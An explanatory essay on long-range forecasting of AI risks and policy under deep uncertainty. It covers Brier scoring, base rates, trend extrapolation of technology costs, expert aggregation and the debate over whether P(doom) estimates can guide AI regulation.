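# Long-range forecasting of AI risks and governance under deep uncertainty

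## What long-range forecasts are and how they are scored

Long-range forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting, ten or more years ahead, what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what harm will follow. Governments have a practical interest in these forecasts because laws take years to write and often longer to change, so many of the systems an AI law ends up governing do not exist when legislators draft it. Forecasters disagree about whether anyone can predict that far ahead, and policy researchers have not agreed on what to do if such predictions are impossible.

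The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. One convention is to call a forecast long-range if its horizon is at least ten years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed old forecasts to learn how far it could rely on its own, used this threshold. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, who scored political forecasts with horizons of up to 25 years, call definitions of "long-range" "conveniently elastic" in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

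### Capability, diffusion and harm

Arguments about the future of AI tend to conflate capability, diffusion and harm, which need separate forecasts. Capability is what a system can do when tested. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use. Harm is the damage that follows, from fraud losses to mass death.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions of each kind. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) begin *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by complaining that public debate about AI rarely produces forecasts precise enough to turn out false. Their panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a capability question about a benchmark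 from the research group METR that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For harm, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers losses from cybercrime and the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. A diffusion question might concern the share of office workers who will use AI every day in 2036.

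How capable AI will become, how widely it will be used and how much harm it will cause are separate forecasting questions. A system that can draft a sound contract changes little until law firms buy it, and many firms may adopt a much weaker system because it is cheap. Harm depends on capability and use, but also on matters outside AI, such as how well banks protect their customers. The evidence for each question also differs. Researchers can run a benchmark within days of a model's release, whereas adoption figures come from surveys and sales data that lag behind, and there are no past cases of the worst harms to count.

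### A date, an outcome and a probability

In 1964 a group of forecasters expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy, which quotes the forecast, points out that nobody can tell whether it came true. It is unclear whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against a measurement.

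A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to score. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers who later tried to check it found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000, so they had to guess. Over a longer horizon, whoever collects the data is more likely to stop or change their method, so a careful forecaster names the source that will be used to settle the question, and a fallback.

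The date also matters because an event is more likely to happen over a longer period. If the chance of some disaster is 1% a year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − 0.99^*T*. This is about 10% over ten years, 22% over 25 and 63% over a century, so two people who forecast 10% and 63% may be assuming the same yearly risk.

Scoring a forecast also requires a numerical probability. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has a good record if she gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one if she gave each 90%. If she only called them "likely", a reader can't tell which she meant. Open Philanthropy found that most old long-range forecasts used words like this or didn't state any level of confidence.

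Even professionals sometimes word forecasts incorrectly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate what share of panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Someone quite sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think it nearly impossible that "rapid" will be the majority view. The institute corrected both the report and the announcement after readers pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

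### The Brier score

The usual method for scoring a forecast once its date arrives comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters of his day could often improve their scores by hedging or by announcing something other than what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score meant to remove that incentive.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

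(*f* − *x*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who puts 90% on an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, she scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions. (Brier's original formula added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2; the version now in common use runs from 0 to 1.)

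A little algebra shows why hedging does not pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is *p* but announces *f*. On her own beliefs, she should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*, which means she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she rounds up to 100% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

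### Why rare events need a baseline

A score of 0.12 may take no skill, even though it is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Tetlock and colleagues had experts judge which of a list of countries and groups would openly become nuclear powers. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of 42 questions, or 12%. This is the base rate, the frequency of an event within a chosen comparison group. Someone who always said "nothing will change" would score 0 on the 88% of questions where that was right and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.12. Someone who always said 12% would do slightly better, at 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. Neither needs to know anything about any particular country, although the second needs the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

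The choice of comparison group also affects the score. Tetlock and colleagues left out places like Iceland and Fiji, which nobody expected to build a bomb. If they had added enough such countries to reach 400 questions, the same five events would have made a base rate of 1.25%, and always forecasting "nothing will change" would have scored 0.0125. So a score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. The usual way to find out is to score a simple rule on the same questions.

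Meteorologists argued about how to score forecasts in the 1880s. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the United States, and Murphy (1996) calculates in *The Finley Affair* that 96.6% of them were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. He wrote that Finley had treated forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were very rare.

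Gilbert was right about the measure, but it would be wrong to conclude that Finley knew nothing. Finley called for a tornado 100 times, and one came on 28 of those occasions, against fewer than 2 in 100 across all his forecasts. He had real information and lost it by answering only yes or no. Treat his answers as probabilities of 100% and 0%, and his Brier score is 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado. Had he said 28% where he said yes and 0.9% where he said no, he would have scored 0.015 and beaten both simple rules. (Those percentages come from hindsight, so this is the most his information could have been worth.)

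### Calibration, and telling cases apart

Finley's trouble shows that a good forecaster needs two separate abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies: of the events she gives 20%, about 20% should happen. The other ability is telling likely cases from unlikely ones, which statisticians measure as "resolution". The Brier score splits exactly into these parts:

Brier score = calibration error + base-rate term − resolution

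With a base rate *b*, the middle term is *b*(1 − *b*), the score for always forecasting the base rate. Calibration error adds to this score, and resolution subtracts from it. Suppose 12 of 100 possible events happen, and a forecaster picks out 20 of the 100 as especially worrying. Eight of those 20 happen, as do four of the other 80.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.250 |
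| 0% for every event | 0.120 |
| 12% for every event | 0.106 |
| 40% for the 20 worrying events, 5% for the rest | 0.086 |
| 80% for the 20 worrying events, 5% for the rest | 0.118 |

Forecasting the 12% base rate for every event gives perfect calibration but no resolution, so calibration alone doesn't show skill. The forecaster in the last two rows sorts the events the same way both times, but in the last row her overconfidence outweighs what she gained by sorting, and she scores worse than someone who knew only the base rate.

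The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities, which is a weakness when forecasting catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second thought it ten times less likely. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which is −ln *f* when an event given probability *f* happens. The two forecasters then score 4.6 and 6.9, and anyone who gave the event zero probability gets an infinite penalty.

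### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

This arithmetic assumes that a probability is meaningful for the event in question. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that it often is not, at least not in the sense an insurer needs. He used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records. He used "uncertainty" where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". An insurer can price the risk of fire in a data centre from records of other building fires, but there are no records of earlier societies that automated most of their scientific research.

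Knight made two concessions that later writers tend to omit. He said that a person facing a single decision still expresses her opinion as a probability and acts on it. He also said that even when cases are unlike one another, one can group a person's judgements about them, and the errors in those judgements then partly cancel. This second concession comes close to describing a forecasting tournament. Even if every question is unique, events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance can still happen a fifth of the time, and that record is some reason to take her next forecast seriously. However, a record of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years to build.

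"Deep uncertainty" is a wider term than Knight's uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, because it can also arise among people who are each confident but disagree. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. In forecasting employment in 2045, for example, one economist may model AI as a tool that makes each worker more productive and another as a replacement for the worker. Even if they agreed on a model, they could still disagree about how far cheaper goods compensate for a lost occupation, and no forecast, however accurate, would resolve that disagreement.

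Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that decision-makers have good reason to lose confidence that they can anticipate technological and social developments, changes in the system they are trying to improve, or what people will want from it later.

AI may pose a harder problem still. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot even list all the large harms they want to assign probabilities to, because some have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. A Brier score covers only the questions somebody thought to write down, so a panel could be well calibrated on all of them and still miss the development that mattered most, with no effect on its score.

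### Four positions

Some researchers would forecast despite the uncertainty, because policymakers will act on some picture of the future and an explicit one is easier to correct. Others don't trust long-range probabilities enough to base AI policy on them. Advocates of robust policies look for measures that do acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if they are best in none. Others would watch for early signs of change and revise the rules as evidence arrives. They disagree about whether forecasts ten years out beat simple baselines, and whether a doubtful probability is more useful to a policymaker than none. They also disagree about how much to give up for safety across many futures, and whether warning of serious harm would come in time to change the rules.

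## The case for forecasting technology and risk decades ahead

Defenders of long-range forecasting seldom think that everything is predictable. Tetlock and colleagues describe a debate between "Radical Skepticism" and "Moderate Meliorism". Radical Skeptics think that forecasting a complex society far ahead is futile because tiny differences in starting conditions can change the course of history, and nobody can measure the world finely enough to detect them. They also think that nobody can tell whether other forces will then push history back or carry it further off course. They therefore attribute good long-range forecasting records to luck.

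Meliorists doubt that societies are so sensitive. In some systems, a push in one direction provokes a push back, which keeps outcomes predictable for longer. Shocks can end this predictability, but they are often partly predictable too. Meliorists therefore expect predictability to fade at different rates in different fields. Tetlock and colleagues compare the forecaster to an engineer who can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. They thought it far-fetched to predict the US president 25 years ahead, and more reasonable to ask about borders and nuclear arsenals, which change slowly. Forecasters' errors still grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear arsenals.

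This claim is modest and hard to refute. A Meliorist can blame a failure on badly chosen experts or an immature science, and a Skeptic can attribute a success to luck. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that both schools can explain away results, and suggest that each should bet in advance. Skeptics might predict that beyond five years experts will be no more accurate than educated non-experts, give or take 0.1 standard deviations. Meliorists might predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. If a well-designed study then found an advantage of 0.4, it would miss the Skeptics' prediction by four times their margin and the Meliorists' prediction by about 1.3 times theirs.

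### Doing nothing is also a forecast

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) write in *A Better Crystal Ball* that "every policy is a prediction." A government cuts taxes because it expects the economy to grow, or imposes sanctions because it expects them to slow a nuclear programme. Inaction is a prediction too, because a government that leaves an AI risk alone for ten years is acting as if the risk were too small or too far off to be worth reducing.

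Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a disaster came. On average, it pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above *C*/*L*. If the precaution costs $1 billion and the loss would be $50 billion, the threshold is 2%. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if she says that nobody can know the probability. She may have other reasons, such as doubting that the precaution would work or expecting to have time to act later, but those are predictions too.

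The argument shows that she can't avoid acting on one side of the threshold, but it provides no evidence about which side is right. She needs a better forecast than her unstated one to judge that. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) uses much the same test, in which a forecast is valuable if the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it.

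Energy policy shows what an unexamined forecast can do. Governments rely on large computer models of the economy and the climate to compare ways of cutting emissions, and these models need estimates of future solar costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 such estimates from nine modelling teams for *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. On average, the teams projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of 6% or more. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall reduces costs to 77% of their starting level, while a 15% annual fall reduces them to 20%.

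Anyone who uses these figures to decide whether solar power is affordable is treating them as forecasts, even though modellers call them "projections" to signal that they don't intend them that way. Many of the models also set a minimum for solar costs, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues point out that a forecast published in 2010, which extended the past relationship between cost and production, came much closer to the actual costs.

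### Extending a trend

Some technologies improve steadily for decades. Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Trend extrapolation means extending a measured trend like this into the future, often on a logarithmic scale, where a constant percentage fall appears as a straight line. Way and colleagues argue that it can work even when nobody can predict which inventions will lower the cost.

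The difficulty is knowing how far to trust the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015) set out to measure this in *How predictable is technological progress?* They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. The noise is a random shock with standard deviation *K*, so *K* = 0.15 means that a typical shock moves the cost by about 15%. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage pushes the price up this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. (Fitting a straight line through the data makes the opposite assumption, that the price will soon return to the line.)

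To make a forecast, they took the average yearly change over the last *m* years and extended it from the latest cost for *τ* years, the forecast horizon. Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks accumulate over the *τ* years, which adds *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The forecaster has also had to estimate the drift from *m* noisy years, so that estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Extending it for *τ* years multiplies any mistake by *τ*, and the variance by *τ*². Adding the two gives

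variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Once the forecast horizon is longer than the past record, most of the error comes from misjudging the trend.

Farmer and Lafond estimate *K* at 0.15 for solar modules. With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.67. This is an error in the logarithm of cost, so it corresponds to a factor of e^0.67, or about 2. The real cost will fall between half and double the forecast about two times in three. With the same data and a twenty-year horizon, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 40) = 1.35, and the factor is about 3.2.

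A forecast with an error that large can still be useful, because the predicted change also grows with the horizon. Solar costs had been falling by about 10% a year, which would take them to about 14% of the starting price after twenty years. If that forecast turned out too low by a factor of 3.2, solar modules would still cost less than half their starting price. The next table repeats the calculation for other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and noise and assuming ten years of data.

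| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | *K* | Forecast for ten years ahead: cost divided by | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 150 | 2.9 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 90 | 5.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 4,400 | 41 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. The forecast for DNA sequencing had a typical error factor of 41, which is too large for planning a laboratory's budget. A health ministry could still have learned from it that sequencing was about to become far cheaper, and that may have been enough to start writing rules on genetic privacy.

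Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time. Of 66 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A version of the model in which a bad year tends to follow another bad year fitted much better. With that correction, the factors for solar modules rise from 2 and 3.2 to about 2.4 and 4.7. Having to estimate *K* from the same short record widens the range further. With five years of data, it doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated *K*².

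Farmer and Lafond then used 33 years of solar prices to forecast the price in 2030. Their equation gives a middle estimate of about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20, in 2013 dollars. They put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. The range is very wide, but they had measured the method's errors on thousands of other forecasts, and few expert panels can offer a record like that. They note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

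Their test had an advantage over real forecasters because they used each technology's whole cost history to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster at the time would have had only the early part. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was among the 13 technologies they dropped. Way and colleagues think that the vast majority of technologies show no lasting fall in cost, so a forecaster also has to judge whether a promising new technology's costs will fall like those of solar modules or rise like those of nuclear power.

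### What happens when a trend breaks

Several of the trends in the data broke. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks, but the errors they measured include the large misses of forecasts made shortly before a break. Solar prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s, which is one reason the forecast range for 2030 is so wide. The method therefore allows trends to break, but it requires future breaks to be about as common and as large as past ones.

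The formula assumes that the drift and *K* stay constant and that the shocks follow a bell curve. It can't account for a change that moves many technologies off their trends together, because a forecaster who pools the technologies' records assumes that their errors will differ. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* reports a similar case. Trend models forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies better than experts did, but every method underestimated progress on almost all of them, probably because new policies and markets had changed the whole sector.

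Switching to another trend offers little protection against forecasting errors. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which costs fall with the total amount produced so far rather than just with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of Wright's law with those of the time-based method and found that they usually had the same sign and a similar size.

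Production of a successful technology often rises exponentially for decades and then levels off as the market fills. Under Wright's law, its cost then falls more slowly too. A forecaster whose data all come from the steep part of the curve has no evidence of where it will flatten. This matters for AI benchmarks because scores can't go above 100% and most records cover only a few years.

A technology that nobody has built yet has no past trend to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for forecasting the costs of such technologies, which Sievert and colleagues proposed in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a design is and how much each unit needs customising, rather than what it would cost. They then applied the rate at which costs had fallen for older technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on wind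 and solar technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method still needs older technologies that resemble the new one, and it is not obvious what those would be for an AI system that can do most scientific research.

Even with good data, forecasters can disagree about which trend to extend. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. Forecasters could reasonably treat them as a single technology that improves everywhere together, or as several that improve separately by region or type. The resulting cost projections differ substantially, even with the same assumed rate of learning. This is deep uncertainty in Lempert and colleagues' sense. The error formula leaves it out because it assumes that everyone has already accepted the same model.

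Finally, the formula is about cost, and Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth. A forecaster can't simply apply the error range from a price trend to the number of people who will use AI in 2040, or the number it will harm.

### Averaging judgements

For many questions, such as whether rival governments will agree to limit military AI, forecasters have no long series of numbers to extend, so they have to rely on judgement. One way to improve that judgement is to ask many people and average their answers.

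The benefit of averaging forecasts can be calculated exactly with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 5%, 10% and 40%, and it does not happen. Their scores are 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.058. The mean of their forecasts is 18.3%, which scores 0.034. The difference, 0.024, is the variance of the three forecasts, and it would have been the same if the event had happened. So the mean forecast always scores better than the forecasters do on average, unless they all agree, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. It won't necessarily beat the best forecaster, but people may not know in advance who that is.

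The accuracy of an average forecast depends on how independent the forecasters' errors are. If each of *n* forecasters makes an independent error with variance *σ*², the error of their average has variance *σ*²/*n*, so averaging twenty-five forecasts would cut the typical error by 80%. But if half the variance comes from an error they all share, perhaps because they read the same overconfident report, averaging twenty-five forecasts would cut the typical error by only 28%, and adding thousands more would hardly help. This is a serious limitation for AI forecasting, where many experts know each other and use the same few benchmarks.

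Forecasters may also disagree because they know different things, in which case a plain average wastes information. If three people each have separate evidence that an event is likely, the group should be more confident than any one of them. Some statistical methods allow for this. Tetlock and colleagues found that one such method did best for five- and ten-year forecasts, while plain averaging did slightly better for 25-year forecasts. They suggest that most of the disagreement at 25 years was noise. Averaging also helped most at the longest horizon.

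### Keeping score

Well-known experts have little reason to replace words like "likely" with numbers. At a June 2026 panel reported in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock said that such experts can lose their reputation in a forecasting contest and can hope for a tie at best.

When experts give their forecasts as numbers, readers can learn how much to discount their confidence. Scoblic and Tetlock report that when the experts in Tetlock's early work were 100% certain something would happen, it happened only 80% of the time. Readers can therefore treat an event that a similar expert calls certain as having roughly an 80% chance.

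Skeptics object that a good forecasting record over five years is no evidence of accuracy over the next fifty. Tetlock and colleagues answer that giving such a record no weight means being certain that some abrupt break has made it worthless, and nobody can be certain of that. This is a fair reply to the most extreme Skeptics, but it doesn't establish how much weight the record deserves, and a Skeptic could accept the reply and still give the record very little. Tetlock himself once said there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy).

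Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much from old forecasts, partly because hardly anyone had planned to check them. The best evidence would come from experiments that compare several methods on many long-range questions, but each would take at least ten years. He concluded that Open Philanthropy should keep making numerical long-range forecasts about its own work, so that it would eventually have a record to learn from.

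Scoblic and Tetlock propose a faster way to check long-range forecasts. They would describe several possible futures, such as one in which China dominates the world in 2050, and then write short-range questions whose answers are more likely in one future than in another, such as whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. They would not ask for the probability of the 2050 outcome directly, because they concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing on political events three to five years away. Suppose an analyst gives the "dominant China" future a 25% chance and thinks such growth is three times as likely in that future as in the others. If the growth happens, she should raise her estimate for that future to 50%. Her growth forecast can be scored within a few years, but she has no way to score her "three times" judgement before 2050.

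## The case against basing AI policy on distant probabilities

People who worry about AI often sum up their view in one number, P(doom), the probability that AI will kill everyone or do comparably permanent damage. The term began as an in-joke, but by October 2026 it was familiar enough that the economics columnist Tim Harford wrote a column about it, *The problem with P(doom)*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

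Tetlock's method for making vague predictions testable is to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait to see what happens. Harford points out that this doesn't help if the outcome is human extinction, because nobody would be left to check. He also doubts that an accurate number would help much. Planners at a mainframe company once forecast world demand for computing power and may have got it right, but they hadn't considered whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

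Harford asks whether P(doom) is a good way to start a conversation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the stronger claim that governments should not act on such numbers. They argue that nobody can justify any particular figure for AI extinction, though they largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability. They do not object to academics or companies using these estimates.

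### Past cases

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can persuade someone who doubts her probability estimate only by counting past cases, deriving the estimate from a theory, or asking them to trust her judgement.

A car insurer estimates risk by counting past cases in a comparison group, such as drivers in the same city. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate the probability that anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

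They admit that this is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct comparison group. In 2015 a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented, but Tetlock noted that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. A forecaster also cannot avoid the problem by calling her probability a personal degree of belief. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that she must still decide what kind of event she is judging, and that her probability depends on that decision.

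The objection is sound for extinction but weaker for smaller disasters, which leave records. Harford describes a new project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. In principle, researchers could extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries this with terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks. The death tolls follow a regular trend across three orders of magnitude. Extending that trend by another seven orders of magnitude, to the whole human race, gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. If the trend curved very slightly downwards, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower, and titotal advises against taking it seriously.

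### Theory

A similar extrapolation works for asteroids because physics supports it. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Scientists can also estimate how much dust would darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and government. Some researchers have estimated the computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control the system.

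Researchers who take the danger seriously concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom), and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that risk modellers have few ways of assigning probabilities to the scenarios they write.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model with four ways for humanity to survive: the technology stalls, people ban it, the AI's goals turn out to be harmless, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. Someone with no idea how likely any of these is might give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, which makes P(doom) 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

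Grossi then points out that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, so oversight is less likely to work if the AI's goals are already harmful. Raising the probability of this last failure to 75% gives a P(doom) of 9.4%. But there may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding four of these to the original model, again at 50% each, gives 0.39%. The higher estimate is 24 times the lower one, although both assume almost no knowledge. Grossi concludes that P(doom) probably has no defensible value or range, except on stated assumptions about the unknown possibilities.

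### Judgement and track records

That leaves forecasters relying on personal judgement. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the upper estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower estimates from superforecasters, and few participants changed their minds. Longer deliberation may not help language models either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a similar question and found that more reasoning barely changed their estimates and widened their stated uncertainty.

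Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster who has no method to show for her estimates of very small risks cannot rely on her track record instead. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. A second does the same, except that she never reports less than 1%, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of the second forecaster's estimates are wrong, each by less than a percentage point. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

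A habit of overestimating rare risks can be detected, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it can't. Their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, as they would in a tournament, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference under either scoring rule, or about 1,000 if all the questions concerned rare events. A simpler check needs fewer still. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, then by her own figures the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none happens, either she was unlucky or her forecasts are too high.

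With enough short-horizon questions, researchers could detect whether forecasters generally exaggerate rare risks. But because of the comparison-group problem, they still couldn't tell whether skill at forecasting rare bank failures carries over to forecasting human extinction from AI.

Some researchers avoid waiting for distant outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This worked as well as ordinary scoring in some studies, including one on Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that when there is little evidence, forecasters will start from the last published median and barely adjust it.

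### Small errors and changes of course

The Radical Skeptics' argument about tiny differences in starting conditions applies to almost any forecast of society decades ahead. Better measurement helps less than one might hope. If the errors in a weather model double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely keeps the forecast useful for only log₂10, or about 3.3, more doublings, which is less than a week.

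Earlier events also shape later ones, and forecasts can change what happens. Grossi suggests that accidents such as Chernobyl made people so wary of nuclear power that research lost its funding, which delayed safer reactors. An alarming AI incident might similarly lead to a ban that slows safety research and then fails, leaving people less able to control later systems.

Predictability does not fade at the same rate for every subject, however. It faded faster for border disputes than for nuclear proliferation. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock et al., 2024) attributes the difference to "causal regularity": proliferation has a few well-defined causes, while border disputes vary from case to case. Specialists in proliferation were almost as good at telling future nuclear powers from other countries over 25 years as over five. P(doom) probably depends on both kinds of question. The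 growth of computing power may be fairly regular, but rival governments' responses to a dangerous system are more like border disputes.

### Radical uncertainty

The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, object to probabilities much more broadly. In their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they reserve probabilities for what Knight called risk, as in card games and motor accidents. In an article summarising the book, Kay recommends handling everything else by admitting ignorance, asking "what is going on here?" and choosing plans that can withstand surprises. He quotes Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of "the obsolescence of a new invention".

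Keynes's colleague Frank Ramsey argued that a person's probabilities can be inferred from the bets she would accept. If her odds break the laws of probability, someone can offer her a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Kay and King answer that sensible people turn down most bets, especially since whoever offers one may know more than they do. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone already has a probability for everything, but it helps a government less, because declining to act on a risk is still a choice.

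King, in his lecture *Embracing Uncertainty* (2025), says that nobody could have attached a probability to a contagious virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019, and that trying to quantify the risk of a pandemic would have got in the way of preparing for one. But health planners needed to know only roughly how often serious pandemics occur, not the city or month in which one would start, and they could estimate that frequency by counting past cases. Tom Chivers (2020), in *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, reasons this way about financial crises. There have been perhaps two global ones in a century, so he considers 20% per decade a reasonable starting point.

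Chivers also denies that numerical forecasts ignore surprises. One forecast of a Bolivian election included a 3% chance of "someone else or another outcome". Forecasters can use past elections to roughly judge whether 3% is enough, but they have no similar record for Grossi's unknown ways to survive. Kay and King's argument is therefore more convincing for AI extinction than for their own example of pandemics.

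### Rules for people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor end their argument with a political claim, that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it would owe everyone who benefits from those models a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

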